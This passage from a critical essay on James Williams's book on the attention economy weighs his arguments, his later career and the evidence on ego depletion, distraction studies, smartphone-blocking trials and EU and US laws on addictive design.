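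Williams's years in advertising show most in his proposals for measurement. He wants companies to turn their mission statements into numbers and track them, and to record users' regret, distraction and progress towards their longer-term goals. His example is Couchsurfing, a site that matches travellers with hosts and had a metric called "net orchestrated conviviality". He also wants companies to measure when a user is especially vulnerable to compulsive behaviour. This could protect people, but a company that still earned money from their time would then know when to approach them.

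He admits that none of this will last unless users have real power over design. He suggests thinking of them as workers who need something like a union, or as taxpayers without representation, since companies tax their attention. In his view, existing research on users doesn't count, because it usually stops at what is good for business. He doesn't say who would choose the representatives or what they could veto, which matters when a product has two billion users who want different things. Akasapriya observed, fairly, that the book mostly describes the problem. The reviewer for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, was more receptive to the reforms but complained of occasional jargon and cliché.

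### Objections and replies

Williams argues that thousands of psychologists, statisticians and designers spend their working days trying to wear down the self-control of phone users. While at Google, he pinned Wikipedia's list of cognitive biases beside his desk, hoping it would make him less susceptible to them, but it didn't help at all. He told Nautilus that personal responsibility matters but can't solve the problem of wasted hours. His argument is a good answer to those who would leave the whole burden on users, but it doesn't show that users are helpless, and he doesn't think they are. He praises Odysseus for having his sailors tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens, and installing an ad blocker is a similar precaution.

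Critics have greeted most new media with alarm. When Nautilus reminded Williams that newspapers had attacked radio in the 1930s, he answered that radio really did help Hitler to power. He also said that people once had a generation or two to get used to a new medium, whereas an app might now reach 150 million users in days. The radio example shows only that some alarms are justified. His point about speed is better, because people need time to develop habits and rules. In the book, Williams also points to how concentrated control has become. Mark Zuckerberg's Facebook had more than two billion users, which Williams says is more people than speak English. These points don't measure the harm, but they do answer the claim that nothing has changed.

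A third objection is that persuasion leaves people free, because nobody forces them to keep watching. In the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of his prize, Williams said that people are alert to the coercion George Orwell described but much less alert to Aldous Huxley's warning that what we desire will control us. His book illustrates this with Aesop's fable of the North Wind and the Sun, in which the wind can't blow a traveller's cloak off, but the sun shines until he removes it himself. Williams calls this persuasion, though the sun gives the traveller no reason to undress and makes him too hot to do anything else. Read that way, the fable supports Williams quite well, since a designer can also change people's surroundings until one choice becomes much easier than the others. His reply shows that people can lose control without anyone using force, but whether they have been wronged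 still depends on whether they would have wanted the result.

Williams also refuses to base his case on addiction. He told Deller that doing so sets the standard for change too high, because a product can deserve reform without being addictive. He is right, and this position spares him an argument over clinical definitions. He had been less careful a few months before the book came out, when he told Nautilus that smartphones and social media were closer to "a drug of some sort" than to a social institution. In the book, he warns that such comparisons are often a sign of moralising.

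Williams is much less persuasive when he dismisses mindfulness as useless for reforming the industry because it is unconnected to the philosophy behind Western democracy. Akasapriya called this a sweeping judgment and pointed out that Buddhism already has a rich vocabulary for attention. That counts against Williams's claim that society lacks the language to discuss the problem.

His weakest reply is to readers who want him to weigh the benefits of digital products against their harms. Williams refuses because he thinks that doing so would concede that technology may work against its users as long as it offers some compensation. But people often accept drawbacks in exchange for benefits, as they may with a free video service that shows advertisements. He is also impatient with calls for stronger evidence. He says scientists will never understand the effects of digital media in the way they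 understand those of drugs, and that waiting for rigorous trials is like asking for proof that an advancing army has bullets in its guns. The comparison assumes that digital media are harmful, which is what a sceptic wants him to show. Uncertainty may be a poor reason to delay a cheap measure, such as making companies disclose what their designs are for. Attention offsets would need stronger evidence, because a regulator couldn't set the charge without knowing how much harm each product did.

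## What has he done since, and how well have his claims held up?

After the book came out, Williams worked as a researcher and teacher, mainly at Oxford. His biography for the Nine Dots Prize, which seems to date from 2019, lists him as a research associate at the Oxford Internet Institute's Digital Ethics Lab, a tutor in the university's computer science department and a visiting fellow at CRASSH in Cambridge. It also describes him as a consultant to companies, non-profits and governments, without naming them. Tristan Harris took their cause to a much larger public, while Williams, as Sifted put it, "opted for a more academic route". Time Well Spent led to the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit, and by 2019 Harris had appeared on several American television programmes.

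### Princeton and the prize board

Each year Princeton's president, Christopher Eisgruber, chooses a book for all new students to read before they arrive. In April 2019 the Nine Dots Prize announced that he had chosen *Stand Out of Our Light*. Williams addressed the entering class that September. He also discussed the book with Eisgruber and other faculty on 9 September, according to the podcast Politics & Polls (2019).

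The day after his address, he told Princeton Alumni Weekly that attention is "a first-order issue", because people can't deal with climate change or any other large problem unless they pay attention to the right things. This is milder than the book's claim that no worthwhile political reform can come first, and easier to accept. He also said that giving up a smartphone would not take anyone out of the attention economy, because every journalist he had talked to spent all day on Twitter, so people who only read the news still got what Twitter rewarded.

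He told The Daily Princetonian that journalism and academia were the institutions he worried about most. A journalist friend had defined courage as writing a piece that matters but won't get clicks. He thought academics were becoming "angstier" and less nuanced, and he called citations "academic retweets". This is his complaint about dashboards applied to universities, and many academics would recognise it. But advertisers don't pay for citations. If citations distort scholarship as clicks distort journalism, a bad metric can do damage without advertising, and changing how websites earn money may fix less than Williams hopes.

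He also said that his friends and former colleagues in the technology industry had been "uniformly positive" about the book and liked that it didn't blame individuals. Not being blamed probably made them easier to win over.

In 2024 Williams became a judge of the Nine Dots Prize, which he had previously won. Cambridge University Press' *Nine Dots Prize question launched* names him as one of three new board members for the 2024/25 cycle, along with the economist Linda Yueh and the palaeontologist Thomas Halliday. The question was "Is data failing us?", a subject related to his years of criticism of what companies measure. The winner was Grace Huckins, a science journalist and lecturer at Stanford. It is unclear whether Williams is still on the board. Nine Dots Prize's *The Board* leaves out all three new members, but it also lists two different people as director of CRASSH, so it may be out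 of date.

Apart from joining the board, Williams seems to have published or said almost nothing in public from 2023 to 2026, on AI or anything else. (The James Williams who writes about the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze is a different person.)

### The gas mask

Many readers will know Williams from *Stolen Focus* (2022), a bestseller by the British journalist Johann Hari. Hari had spent three months in Provincetown, on Cape Cod, without a smartphone or a computer that could go online. His concentration came back, and he thought he had solved the problem, but within a few months of returning home he was looking at screens for four hours a day again.

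Williams told Johann Hari that going offline had been a mistake. In *Your attention didn’t collapse. It was stolen* (2022), an extract from Hari's book published in The Guardian, Williams compares going offline to wearing a gas mask outdoors two days a week as an answer to pollution. It might help for a while, but it can't last and doesn't reduce the pollution. Hari calls Williams "the most important philosopher of attention in the western world". He also calls him a former Google engineer, but other accounts describe his job as that of a strategist.

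Williams had made the same point to Sifted in 2019, when he quoted Aristotle's remark that it is disgraceful to be unable to use our good things. He wants people to keep their phones and companies to change them. The gas mask comparison is a good way to explain why, but it relies on two claims that need evidence, that the design of digital products harms people and that individual precautions don't last.

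### Does willpower run out?

Part of Williams's evidence of harm comes from the "ego-depletion" hypothesis in psychology, which holds that willpower is finite, so using it on one thing leaves less for the next. He argues that religion and custom once made many choices for people, who now have to use up willpower setting their own limits. His claim about poverty and willpower rests on the same idea, since poor people face more hard trade-offs every day.

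The hypothesis became famous through an experiment that Roy Baumeister and colleagues published in 1998. They put freshly baked chocolate cookies and a bowl of radishes in front of hungry students, and let some of them eat only the radishes. Everyone then worked on a puzzle that had no solution. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 for the students who had eaten chocolate. A 2010 review of 198 tests of the idea put the average effect at 0.62 standard deviations, which is large for psychology.

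Reviews of this kind can mislead, because journals prefer to publish experiments that worked. In 2016 Martin Hagger and colleagues reported a test that 23 laboratories had run using the same plan, with 2,141 participants. Some people did a letter-spotting task with an awkward rule that made them hold back their first response, while others did an easy version. Both groups then took a second test of self-control. The harder task's effect on the second test was 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Baumeister objected that the first task was a poor way to tire anyone's willpower. Kathleen Vohs, who had worked with him on the theory, then led another test with different tasks, in 36 laboratories with 3,531 participants, and her team reported an effect of 0.06 in 2021. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen tired person would do worse than a randomly chosen rested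 person about 52% of the time.

The first of these results was two years old when the book came out. Williams does write "so-called" and "hypothesis", but in his next paragraph he relies on the idea to argue that digital distraction is a matter of social justice. That argument now needs other support. His claim that phones gradually make people more impulsive is harder to judge, because the experiments covered minutes and he is talking about years. Much of his case doesn't depend on willpower running out, since someone interrupted by notifications forty times a day loses her place each time, however much self-control she has left.

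### The ten lost IQ points

In 2017 Williams told Nautilus that repeated distractions lower people's "effective IQ" by up to 10 points, more than twice the drop from long-term marijuana use. Hari repeats the figure in *Stolen Focus* and, according to Publishers Weekly, attributes it to studies of workers distracted by emails and phone calls.

The figure comes from a 2005 Hewlett-Packard publicity campaign about "infomania". The company paid Glenn Wilson, a psychologist at King's College London, to run a small experiment. Eight people took reasoning tests in quiet conditions and again while phones rang and emails arrived, and scored about 10 points lower with the distractions. Newspapers often confused them with the roughly 1,100 people who had answered a separate survey for the same campaign. Wilson never published the experiment in a journal, and he later complained that the press had misrepresented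 it. The comparison with marijuana came from the publicity, and Wilson hadn't tested the drug.

Eight people are far too few to support a figure for everyone. Even if the figure were right, it would only show that people do worse on a test while a phone is ringing, as they might if someone were drilling next door. Williams allows for this with the word "effective", but his comparison with a long-term drug habit suggests lasting damage, which the experiment couldn't have detected.

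There is better evidence for the modest claim. *Stolen Focus* describes an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University in which 136 students sat a test, some with their phones off and others receiving occasional text messages. The students who got messages did 20% worse on average. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam*, a 2025 paper on phones and distraction, cites a finding that interruptions of only 2.8 seconds increased people's errors on a task with a fixed sequence of steps. The same paper reports mixed evidence for a bolder idea, that a phone reduces people's mental capacity just by lying within sight. Two early experiments found this effect, but later studies have had mixed results.

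### What 200,000 people thought of their apps

Williams's case needs evidence that products which take more of people's time serve them worse. The closest he came was a survey that Time Well Spent ran with Moment, an app that records how long its users spend in other apps. They showed 200,000 people how much time they spent in their most-used apps and asked them to rate each one. Nautilus reported that heavier use of an app was associated, on average, with lower satisfaction.

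The sample was huge, but it was probably skewed toward people already worried about their phone use, since they had installed an app to track it. Seeing their total time just before giving a rating may also have made them harsher. The average has two possible explanations. Heavy users of an app may like it less than light users do, or time-consuming apps, such as games, may be less popular than ones people use briefly, such as calendars. Only the first would suggest that extra time in the same app makes people unhappier with it, and even then the unhappiness may come first and lead people to scroll more.

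Still, the survey's question was the right one, because the simplest way to find out whether viewers welcomed or regretted an hour of watching is to ask them. It also made sense to show people their totals first, since Williams cares about what they think on reflection. A company could improve on the survey by asking a random sample of its own users, then asking again after changing the design.

### Two weeks without mobile internet

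Experiments can show more, because they change what people do and then measure the result. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025), 467 people agreed to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and use the internet on a computer. One group started the block at once and the other waited two weeks, so the researchers could compare people with and without mobile internet over the same period. The app also recorded whether the block was on, as Hersko explained in *Two-week smartphone internet block unlocks health benefits, study finds*, so the researchers did not have to rely on participants' own reports.

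In the first group, average screen time fell from 314 minutes a day to 161. Attention, mental health and wellbeing all improved on average, and 91% of participants improved on at least one. To test attention, the researchers showed people pictures that faded into one another and asked them to press a key for cities but not for mountains. Castelo and colleagues compared the improvement in attention to reversing ten years of age-related decline. Participants also spent more time exercising, being outdoors and seeing other people, which is close to what Williams says people want from their lives.

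Symptoms of depression improved by 0.56 standard deviations, which the paper describes as larger than the average effect of antidepressants. That comparison is too generous, because drug trials subtract the improvement of patients who took a placebo, whereas the 0.56 measures how much people changed from their own starting point. Participants knew what they had given up and may have expected to feel better. Expectation is less likely to explain the attention result, since it is hard to score well on a dull test just by expecting to.

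Only 57% of participants installed the blocking app, and about a quarter kept the block on for the full two weeks, according to McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*. Ferdinand notes that those who kept it on for at least ten days had better attention and mental health than the others before the study began, so the results may not apply to everyone.

This partly supports Williams's view of individual precautions. Even volunteers found the block hard to keep up, and two weeks after it ended the first group's screen time was back up to 265 minutes a day, though that was still 49 minutes less than at the start. A smaller change may last better. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?*, a 2024 paper, describes a German trial that asked some people to give up their smartphones for a week and others to use them for an hour less each day.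 Both groups felt better than people who carried on as usual, and four months later the benefits were stronger and more stable among those who had only cut down. The participants reported their own phone use, which people do badly, but the result counts against the idea that personal limits can't have lasting effects.

Neither trial tests Williams's main claim, which is about design. Blocking mobile internet removes maps and work email along with endless feeds, so it can't show whether the trouble comes from products built to hold attention or simply from having internet access on a phone. To test that, researchers would need to give people two versions of the same app, one designed to increase time on site and the other to serve goals the users had chosen. The companies that own the apps could run this experiment most easily, but they have little reason to publish the results.

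### Addictive design and the law

When The Daily Princetonian asked Williams in 2019 for an example of good regulation, he chose net neutrality, which stops internet providers from giving favoured websites a faster connection. Lawmakers have since come much closer to his subject. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks that their design creates, including risks to users' wellbeing, and to explain the main criteria their recommendation systems use. In 2024 TikTok agreed to withdraw from the EU a scheme that gave people points for watching videos. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the Act. In the United States, New York and California passed laws in 2024 restricting "addictive feeds" for children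 unless a parent consents. Williams wanted protection for adults too, and given his view of cookie notices, he might well doubt that another request for consent would help much. Companies have mostly changed their products to help users restrain themselves. In 2018 Apple and Google added tools that let people see and limit their screen time, which in Williams's terms are better gas masks. The European rules on recommendation systems come nearest to the disclosure he asked for, but a company can explain why a video appeared without revealing the targets on its designers' dashboards.
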